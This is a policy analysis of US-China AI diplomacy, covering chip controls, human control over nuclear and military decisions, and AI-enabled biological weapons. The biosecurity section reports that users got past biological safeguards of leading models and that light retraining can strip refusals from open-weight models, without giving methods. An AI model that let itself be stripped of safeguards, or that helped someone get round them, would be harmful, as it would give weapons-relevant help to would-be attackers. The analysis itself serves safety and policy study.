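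He has in mind an agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Chinese governments would review powerful models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would stop companies from releasing them as open-weight models. He thinks other countries would have to follow, because none has an AI industry independent of both. Without an agreement, he warns, China might restrict a dangerous model at home but still let companies export open-weight versions that could disrupt Western networks.

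McGuire replies that the controls matter more each year, because every new generation of models needs more computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), a podcast in which the two debate this, he says Chinese developers complain of a shortage of computing power. He also concedes that the law lets them train models on American cloud services, a loophole that Mallaby thinks may matter more than the controls. If McGuire is right about the trend, Washington would be trading away its leverage just as it was growing, but if Mallaby is right, that leverage is already weak and will weaken further.

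McGuire would keep chip controls out of the safety talks and use them as outside pressure that eventually makes China negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep chips off the agenda. They specifically reject giving China better chips in return for restricting its open-weight models, which is close to the trade Mallaby would consider. The Carnegie Endowment opposes any such "chips for safety" bargain too.

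Paul Triolo doubts that the two subjects can be kept apart. Domino Theory quotes him as arguing that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Chinese leaders' statements lend this some support. A column in Jewish World Review quotes Xi as warning in July against "overstretching the national security concept", and argues that officials in Beijing fear AI safety will become another excuse for restrictions.

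Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of Triolo's argument. China attended the New York talks and agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, even though the United States had kept its controls on the most advanced chips and China's commerce ministry had denounced Amodei's essay only days before. But those agreements required very little of China. Nobody knows whether China would accept limits on its models while the United States was tightening the controls, and Triolo's argument is more convincing for that kind of deal.

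A trade would also be hard to carry out fairly. China could abandon its promises on safety at any time and keep using the chips it had received. The United States could release chips in stages as China met agreed conditions, but only if it could check that China had met them.

### Too vague, or too early

Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School, whom Mallaby cites, doubts that a treaty could define unacceptable uses of AI. A nuclear weapon looks different from a civilian reactor, but the same AI model can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief. Banning that ability would also remove a useful defence.

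Supporters of red lines reply that definitions can improve. The Global Call cites the frameworks that AI companies already use and a list, begun in 2026 by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, of ways AI could assist chemical weapons. This answer works better for some of the Beijing red lines than for others. Engineers can build a test for autonomous hacking, but there is no comparable test for "unduly" seeking power, and two rival governments would probably interpret the word to suit themselves. Goldsmith's objection is therefore a good reason to begin with only one or two measurable lines.

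Critics also say that it is too early to negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander favor building trust first. The Asia Society describes a split between expertise and authority in both governments, which is a practical obstacle because negotiators could agree on a threshold that nobody at home has the power to apply.

Those who want to move sooner reply that waiting has risks too. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries, most with ties to the state, and argues that rules will become harder to impose as commercial networks grow. The Venice scientists also wanted verification methods ready before the most dangerous systems arrived.

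The two governments could define one forbidden behaviour and agree how to test for it now, before they are ready to accept a limit. They could then settle the threshold and the consequence of crossing it once each had an agency able to enforce them. Supporters of pacing would object that a model might cross the threshold before the governments had agreed what it should be.

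## Human control over nuclear weapons and other major military decisions

The United States and China already agree that a person, not an AI system, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a principle that resembles a red line. Biden and Xi affirmed it in Lima in 2024. In 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on a similar principle for other major military action, although Beijing has not confirmed this. Both principles apply near the end of a long chain of military judgements, and AI can influence the earlier ones.

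### What the Lima statement covers

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves out the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the choice of targets, the drafting of war plans and the advice that commanders give a president. A government could use AI for all of these and still comply. The word "maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither side had to change anything. The statement also doesn't define "human control".

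According to the American readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This statement is much broader, but it does not prohibit anything.

The United States had already set itself a wider rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy at the time. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. These actions include giving the president warning and advice, as well as the launch itself. A month before Lima, the Biden administration put a related prohibition into a national security memo, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

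In the Lima statement, Biden and Xi mentioned human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, not over the execution of a launch, but commentators sometimes credit the statement with more. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. Shanahan is a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, and the principle he describes is close to American policy.

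### How AI could shape the decision without making it

NC3, the network that warns of attack and carries launch orders, works in stages. The table below simplifies them.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do | Covered by the Lima statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Officers choose possible targets and write attack options, often years ahead | Sort intelligence, suggest targets, compare options | No |
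| Warning | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Separate missiles from harmless signals | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and who launched it | Combine many reports into one estimate | No |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on the options | Predict the enemy's next move, recommend a response | No |
| Decision | The leader orders a nuclear strike or holds back | Take the leader's place | Yes |
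| Execution | Staff authenticate and send the order, and crews launch | Route the message, change a target, release the weapon | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the statement covers the execution of a strike, because the leader has already made the decision by then. An AI system that launched without an order would plainly violate the statement. But if a leader ordered a strike and software then changed one of the targets, a government could argue that a human had still decided to use nuclear weapons.

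A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and detecting it and briefing a president would use up much of that time. The president might have ten minutes or less to decide and could not personally check the radar data. Other people or machines would supply the estimate of what is happening, the options and the recommended response.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI warning system checks for an attack once a day, never misses a real one, and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Its makers could truthfully call it 99.99 percent accurate. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the system would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. In a grave crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in 1,000, about 91 percent of its alarms would be real. A leader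 who knew only that the system was 99.99 percent accurate might retaliate against an attack that never happened, even though a human had made the decision.

People have caught false warnings of nuclear attack before. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report to be false, partly because he knew the system was new and expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. An officer who receives one combined estimate from several AI tools may find it harder to see where a mistake came from, especially if the tools have been right for years.

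AI could still have a proper place in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Better software could recognise sunlight on clouds instead of mistaking it for a missile launch, and a leader who trusts the warning system has less reason to launch early out of fear. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible gains in maintenance and operational planning, but warns that some of the risks come from the nature of machine learning. The first of its five principles is meaningful human control throughout nuclear decision-making, which covers more than the final choice.

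Both countries seem to be moving AI into these earlier stages. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the Lima principle was an important point of agreement. But she saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, AsiaOne reported. Such integration would be consistent with the Lima statement.

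### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The evidence for the wider principle is what Bessent told CNBC after the meeting. He described it in three ways, which Reuters quoted:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

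The first version covers any military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. The third applies only to launching an operation, so it might not cover what AI does after the fighting begins. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, where people choose words less carefully than in a negotiated text. But no published American text appears to contain the clause, so only his remarks are available to interpret.

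The Chinese account doesn't confirm the clause. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but he doesn't mention military operations. The fuller Chinese-language readout has the same general sentence. The only agreement it lists is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries. It mentions AI again only where Trump names "super intelligence", alongside farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation.

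Xi's sentence is poor evidence of a new military agreement because, according to the Chinese readout, he said almost the same thing in talks at the White House two months earlier, in September. It could still be Beijing's way of referring to the agreement that Bessent described.

China hasn't denied Bessent's account either, and the principle fits its public position. Shen Jian, its ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June that weapons should remain under human control and that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation, AsiaOne reported. Most likely, Xi agreed with a general remark about human control and Bessent described it in more specific terms. Beijing could settle the question with a short public statement.

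### What "major" and "involved" leave open

Neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of a wider war, and an action can be major by one of these measures but not another. A single drone sinking a Chinese patrol boat near Taiwan would be a tiny operation, but it could start a war. A cyberattack on a power grid might kill nobody directly and involve no soldiers in the field. Some small actions almost have to be automatic. Warships already carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. Neither navy is likely to give these guns up.

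A threshold based on the risk of escalation would suit the two countries best, since both fear a war that neither side ordered. It would require a human to approve any attack on the other country's forces or territory, whatever its size. Purely defensive fire could be exempt, though commanders would sometimes disagree about what counts as defence.

"Involved" is even looser. It could mean that a person approves every target, approves a whole plan once, watches the system with the power to stop it, or only receives a report. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets for an air campaign and one officer has eight hours to review them, or about 29 seconds for each. If the officer approves them all, a human has been involved, but the AI system has in practice chosen the targets.

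Human control matters because the American and Chinese armed forces both expect AI to do more in conventional war. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. AsiaOne reported that he cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

Existing national policies are similarly open to interpretation. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force, which commanders can interpret differently for a missile battery and a bombing campaign. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has called for limits, but in 2018 it described those weapons very narrowly, listing as one feature that nobody could stop them once they had started. A drone with an off switch might therefore fall outside the description even if it picked its own targets.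 Unless both governments also agreed on what the two words mean, they could sign up to Bessent's clause without changing any of their weapons.

Jiang's call for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" addresses this problem. A usable definition would have to specify what the person knows, how much time they have and whether they can refuse. For example, the two sides might require that an officer see the evidence for a strike as well as the machine's conclusion. They might also require that no strike go ahead if the officer doesn't respond, whether because they are asleep, overwhelmed or for any other reason.

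### Bringing in other nuclear powers

In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the Lima statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and taking it into the United Nations and other multilateral bodies, according to AI Safety in China. He also proposed adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk.

Extending the commitment to other nuclear-armed countries is partly done. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control over actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise already goes further than the Lima statement, so the benefit of including Britain and France would be a common text with China.

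Russia would be hard to bring into a worldwide accord. The United States had wanted one since at least June 2023, when Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on nuclear policy. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that he wanted the accord to specify that AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the loop. Sullivan later wrote in Arab News that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

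Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had an obvious opportunity to take up the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI. Perhaps Russia still objected, or perhaps nobody proposed including it. The promised dialogue could cover AI, although the leaders set no date for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

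Human control may be easier for China to discuss than most nuclear subjects. Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and a deal on numbers could make that gap permanent. A rule requiring human control would apply equally to a country with 600 warheads and one with 5,000. An analysis published by the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy network that favours restraint, calls the emphasis on human control a "modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control talks.

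### Adding rules to the principle

Sun considers a total ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and wants the two sides to find red lines that both can accept. He has good reason, because both countries already seem to be adding AI there. A total ban would also require them to agree on what counts as AI in systems full of ordinary software, and it would rule out tools that make false alarms less likely.

His more detailed rules could be written as a list of prohibited functions. For example, the two governments could agree that no AI system may confirm by itself that an attack is under way, raise the alert level of nuclear forces, change a target after the leader's order or send a launch order. Each item would cover a step that the Lima statement omits or leaves unclear. AI could still sort radar signals or predict when a missile needs repair.

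Rules for permitted uses would be harder to write. A rule might require that two unconnected kinds of sensor detect an attack before an AI system reports one, or that officers always see the system's record of false alarms beside its estimate. These precautions would help with errors like the false alarm Petrov caught. But discussing them in detail could reveal how each side's warning network works and how to fool it. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on the rule and keeping their own figures secret.

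Jiang and Sisson both propose keeping AI from attacking the other side's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) on its own. Their proposals aim to prevent an attack that nobody ordered, but would not stop a president from ordering one.

A full ban on interfering with the other side's nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, would protect them better than a ban on autonomous attacks alone. But it would also limit conventional operations more, because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An American commander who wanted to disrupt China's conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan might have to leave those links alone. Spying is another difficulty, because software hidden in a network to collect information can look much like software placed there to disable it. Neither government is likely to give up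 that kind of spying, so a ban on autonomous attacks is a more realistic first step.

### How the proposals compare with each country's record

The published policies of the two countries overlap on the final decision and differ on most of the rest.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control (Lima, 2024) | Human control (Lima, 2024) |
| Steps that inform or carry out the decision | Human in the loop for critical actions (2022 policy) | Less detailed in public |
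| Using nuclear weapons first | Keeps the option | Promises never to do so |
| Conventional weapons | "Appropriate" human judgement over force (2023 directive) | Weapons should remain under human control |
| Text of the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

The United States could therefore accept much of a list of prohibited functions without changing its 2022 policy. China would have to say more about its own procedures than it has before. Its promise never to use nuclear weapons first helps a little, because a country that strikes only after an attack has less need for AI to speed up its decision. But accurate warning is still just as important, since a false alarm could convince Chinese leaders that another country had already attacked.

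The Seoul summit, part of a series on responsible military AI, is the most revealing item in the table. Its September 2024 text called for human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, which is nearly the American formula. China declined to endorse the text, then accepted the Lima wording two months later. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed, he declined to speak for the Chinese, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

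China may have accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul formula because of their wording. The Seoul formula covered the steps before and after the decision, while the Lima statement covered only the decision itself. If that was the reason, China will probably resist any extension to warning and advice. Alternatively, Beijing may have preferred an understanding between two equal powers to a text from a summit hosted by an American ally. But China endorsed the more general call to action from the first summit in the series, which two American allies held in The Hague in 2023, so the first explanation is somewhat more likely.

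The two governments also divide responsibility for AI differently. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI and also handles nuclear weapons. The American government has no equivalent single office, as AsiaOne noted, and the Treasury secretary announced the Shenzhen understanding. Nuclear officers from both countries would have to join the talks before anyone could write rules for warning systems.

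### Whether the Lima statement cost anything

The obvious criticism of the Lima statement is that Biden and Xi only promised to keep doing what they were already doing. No leader wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, least of all in China, where the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made a similar complaint about the three-power declaration of 2026, telling reporters that "we need much more than rhetoric" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt).

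Sullivan conceded part of this that day, telling reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He worried about the long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in these fields. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and pointed out that the two leaders had not had this agreement when they met a year earlier. He also said he was not predicting further steps.

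Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, responded to the criticism that the statement was "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". He argued that nothing is easy in the US-China relationship because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk.

Sullivan and the critics are partly talking about different things. The critics mean military concessions, and they are right that neither country gave up a weapon or a plan it wanted. Sullivan means the political difficulty of agreeing with a rival on a nuclear subject. GZERO Media's account of months of Chinese resistance to nuclear talks suggests that this difficulty was real. China's refusal in Seoul also shows that it wasn't willing to accept every statement about human control.

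Records of the negotiations would help settle how much the wording mattered. If Chinese officials removed a reference to warning or advice, they must have thought the words could constrain them. If they accepted the first draft and argued only about when to announce it, the critics' case would be stronger.

Changes in behaviour since 2024 would be better evidence of whether the Lima statement has had an effect. Examples would be either country's armed forces cancelling an automated system because of the statement, writing it into a manual, or requiring a person at a stage that had lacked one. No such change is public, though many would be secret. The statement permits the integration of AI that Saalman describes, so that integration doesn't directly count against it, but it does show that the statement has not kept AI out of the surrounding systems.

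Another test of the Lima statement is whether either government will accept a rule that stops it from doing something useful. A promise not to let AI confirm an attack would be such a rule, because automatic confirmation could save minutes when a leader has very few. If China accepted that after refusing the Seoul text, Sullivan could fairly call the Lima statement a start. If both governments only repeat that humans should be in control, as Xi did in Shenzhen, there will be little reason to think the statement changed what either was willing to do.

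## AI-enabled biological weapons

Many experts think the United States and China could agree more easily on biological weapons than on any other AI danger. Both governments have renounced these weapons, and both most fear their use by a terrorist or lone criminal, whom neither wants to help. AI could give such a person knowledge that used to take years of training. But the evidence that it already does so is mixed, and each country suspects the other of dangerous biological research.

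### Why the two countries' interests overlap

An engineered virus released in one country could reach the other by air within days. China Daily's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* quotes Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, as saying that this and other AI dangers "do not respect borders" (Zhu, 2026). A government could not protect its people by requiring only its own companies to take precautions.

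Both countries also belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the United States ratified in 1975 and China joined in 1984. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution, which both countries supported, obliges every country to keep such weapons from non-state actors. An agreement aimed at terrorists would therefore help both governments carry out existing duties, and it would fit Washington's focus on non-state actors.

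Experts close to both governments have already agreed on much of the substance. After a series of Track II meetings, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement asking governments to treat misuse by non-state actors as a shared priority, jointly assess the risks of AI in biology and make the screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. The two organisations also agree that nobody should ever create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

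In April 2026 the scientists who had drafted the Beijing red lines met again in London. They urged countries to work together to prevent AI-enabled biological misuse, which they described as a common threat, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Their statement also recommended international coordination on DNA screening, according to Shanghai AI Lab's *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University named biosecurity as a field where attack capabilities are spreading to non-state actors, AI Safety in China reported.

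These experts worry about two kinds of AI. General-purpose models can explain biology and help solve laboratory problems, which may allow less skilled people to attempt an attack. Biological design tools, which are specialised programs that predict or propose proteins and genetic sequences, could help skilled people make something more harmful than what exists in nature, according to NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*. Nearly all the recent trials concern general-purpose models.

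### How much AI helps a novice

The largest public laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models gave novices little benefit. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

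Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at one task, growing cells, with 69 percent completing it compared with 55 percent of the other group. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people in the AI group thought less of the models' help at the end than near the beginning.

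Because so few people finished, the trial could not detect a moderate effect on the whole process. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely, but a tenfold gain is very unlikely for models of that generation.

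AI helped far more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the comparison somewhat favors the novices because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

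The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so more skilled users might gain more. In 2025, a leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical virology laboratory problems cited by Zhang and colleagues.

The results of the two trials are compatible. A model can supply facts and advice, but a novice still has to handle delicate materials, notice when something has gone wrong and repeat the work until it succeeds. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Both trials may therefore have left out the people AI helps most.

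They also tested models that are now about 18 months old. Models have improved greatly since then, and no public laboratory trial of comparable size has tested the newest ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, provides more recent but weaker evidence. In its trial, novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. But the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

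AI companies have added safeguards before the evidence was conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections, partly because novices in its trials had produced noticeably better plans for acquiring biological weapons with the model's help. That summer OpenAI began treating some of its models as highly capable in biology. Both companies said they could not rule out that a model would meaningfully help a novice, and both added filters and other restrictions.

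Some people have since tried to misuse the models. In September 2026 Anthropic documented its first cases of misuse that could support weapons development, and Google reported one user who had tried to write a guide to developing such a weapon, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). These cases show that some users are interested, but not that anyone came close to a working weapon.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

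Tests of Chinese models have mostly measured their safeguards. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Shanghai AI Lab found that determined users could get past the biological safeguards of leading models from both countries. The lab is backed by the Chinese state, so its decision to publish this about Chinese as well as American models suggests that Beijing tolerates open discussion of the problem.

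The US government has published little on whether Chinese models help people make biological weapons. In July, its testing centre, CAISI, and the centre's British counterpart, UK AISI, examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 but tested only its hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, used a set of general science problems that included biology. A good score on those could mean that a model is useful for medicine, weapons or both.

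Neither government can therefore point to a public result, produced by a method the other accepts, that shows how dangerous a particular model is.

### Four things the governments could do together

Most proposals fall under four headings, and both countries already do something at home on each.

| Measure | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developers run biological tests, and CAISI tests some models under voluntary agreements | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have published biological red lines and warning signs, which are voluntary |
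| Safeguards in models and design tools | Leading companies filter dangerous questions; California requires large developers to disclose their safety practices | Companies must block forbidden content; Framework 2.0 lists weapons knowledge as a risk |
| Screening of DNA orders | A 2024 federal framework covers buyers with federal research money; a Senate bill would make screening mandatory | The Biosecurity Law restricts equipment and grades research by risk, but does not set out a detailed screening system |
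| Warnings of suspected misuse | Companies publish reports on misuse; California requires reports of critical incidents | AI regulations require some incident reporting |

The exchange of red-teaming methods that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would cover biological weapons. Washington has also suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A common test would need an agreed kind of participant, a comparison group without AI and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. The trial by Hong and colleagues had all three, so its design could be a starting point. But the trial lasted eight weeks and required a full laboratory, which few companies would accept before every release. A shorter test without laboratory work could identify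 the models that need a longer trial.

**Safeguards.** General-purpose models can refuse dangerous requests, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for suspicious users. Biological design tools are harder to safeguard because university researchers make many of them and give them away. Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the expert review of the same name, reports that 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Few such tools have any safeguards. The two governments could make safeguards a condition of research grants for the riskiest tools without regulating their AI companies. China could use Framework 2.0, which places AI that designs pathogens in its top two grades of risk, to decide which tools count as the riskiest.

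**DNA screening.** Someone who has only a digital genetic sequence needs physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real institution with a legitimate use for the material. If it is not satisfied, it refuses the order and may alert the authorities. It keeps records so that investigators can trace a sale later.

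Many large companies already screen voluntarily under a common protocol from an industry group whose members have included the Chinese company BGI. But a company that does not screen saves time and money, and a buyer turned away by one supplier can look for a less careful one, perhaps abroad. If only one country required screening by law, buyers could still look for such suppliers elsewhere.

American policy is unfinished. The 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, but it did not cover other buyers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration promised stricter enforcement and a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. In 2026 leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft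 AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), wants screening that adapts as AI changes the sequences people can design.

China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 bars individuals from owning controlled biological equipment, with fines of up to 10 million yuan, and separate regulations cover laboratories that handle pathogens. Shanghai AI Lab's survey of Chinese law lists no specific duty to screen DNA orders, although the lab supports making screening mandatory.

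An AI company may find that a customer seeking help with a biological weapon is in the other country. The new incident channel could carry a warning, but the governments have not said whether it covers suspicions. Most suspicions will be wrong, because vaccine researchers and weapon-makers ask many of the same questions. According to NTI, Anthropic considered the user's country and the credibility of their institution, among other signs, and its filters still let some worrying answers through because the work seemed legitimate. Chinese officials would object if American companies treated Chinese scientists as suspects because of where they live. A workable rule might limit warnings to cases where a company has evidence of a plan, such as an attempt to buy materials.

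### The Convention, the Tianjin guidelines and Trump's proposal

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no routine way to check that members comply. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. China has since called repeatedly for a legally binding protocol and blames the United States for the lack of one.

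Trump seemed to reopen the question on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't explain how it would work. AI could perhaps search satellite images, trade records and scientific papers for signs of a hidden programme. But the same fermenting equipment can make vaccines, beer or a weapon, so the system would still mostly produce suspicions that someone would have to check on site.

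The proposal showed American interest in verification, which Beijing had long asked for in principle, but in a form Beijing was unlikely to welcome. China wants rules that all members negotiate, while Trump described a system that the United States would lead. Whoever builds such a system also chooses its data and decides what looks suspicious. Beijing still calls for a negotiated protocol and does not appear to have accepted the offer. The two governments' AI announcements of September 2026 mention neither the system nor the Convention.

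The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are a more modest precedent, but people in both countries finished them. Scholars at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed them with an international network of science academies and published them in 2021. The guidelines contain ten principles that universities and governments can use to write codes of conduct for scientists, on subjects such as ethics, training, risk management and publication. Shanghai AI Lab cites the principle on publication, under which scientists should weigh the benefits of sharing their work against the potential harm.

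The guidelines are voluntary and contain little that would settle a dispute about an AI model. They are valuable as a precedent mainly because Chinese and American scholars agreed on a text about laboratory conduct while their governments were accusing each other of starting a pandemic. A supplement for people who build biological design tools would be a natural next step, and neither government would have to sign it.

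### The problem of open-weight models

Filters and monitoring work only while a company controls its model, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains what changes after release. It comes from Concordia AI and Z.ai, which is itself a major Chinese developer of open-weight models.

A small amount of further training can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Running and retraining the largest models still takes money and skill, which would stop most lone criminals. But one capable team could remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else, and the original developer could not see who was using it.

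Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do, not by how it behaves at release. By that standard, a model that would be acceptable behind a company's filters might be too dangerous to publish. They recommend delaying or restricting the release of medium-risk models and suspending the release of the most dangerous ones. Z.ai followed part of this advice with GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it let vetted security partners examine the model first and published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations.

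Removing hazardous material from a model's training data may be the most durable safeguard, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist later tampering much better and perform as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information from elsewhere, and researchers don't yet know exactly which material to remove.

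Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 shows another difficulty. Developers often assess how much risk a new model adds to what people can already download. This is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is freely available. But if American and Chinese companies each measure their models against the other country's latest, each release can look almost harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Tse and colleagues also warn about this build-up. A fixed limit that applied to both countries would prevent it, which neither country can do alone.

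Beijing could easily see American pressure on open models as an attack on its industry. Hall (2026) reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against pressing China to restrict free models because Chinese companies rely on them to win users abroad.

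Some American proposals would confirm that suspicion. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, recommends that the US government test Chinese models, use the results to justify restrictions and take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". A Chinese official who reads that plan has little reason to help American testers, even though testing may well reveal real dangers.

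The United States would also have trouble asking for a ban, because its policy encourages open-weight models and its companies publish them. A rule would have a better chance if it applied equally to both countries' models and only above an agreed level of biological ability, which would leave most open-weight models unaffected. It could require developers to show that they had removed hazardous training data and tested an altered version of the model.

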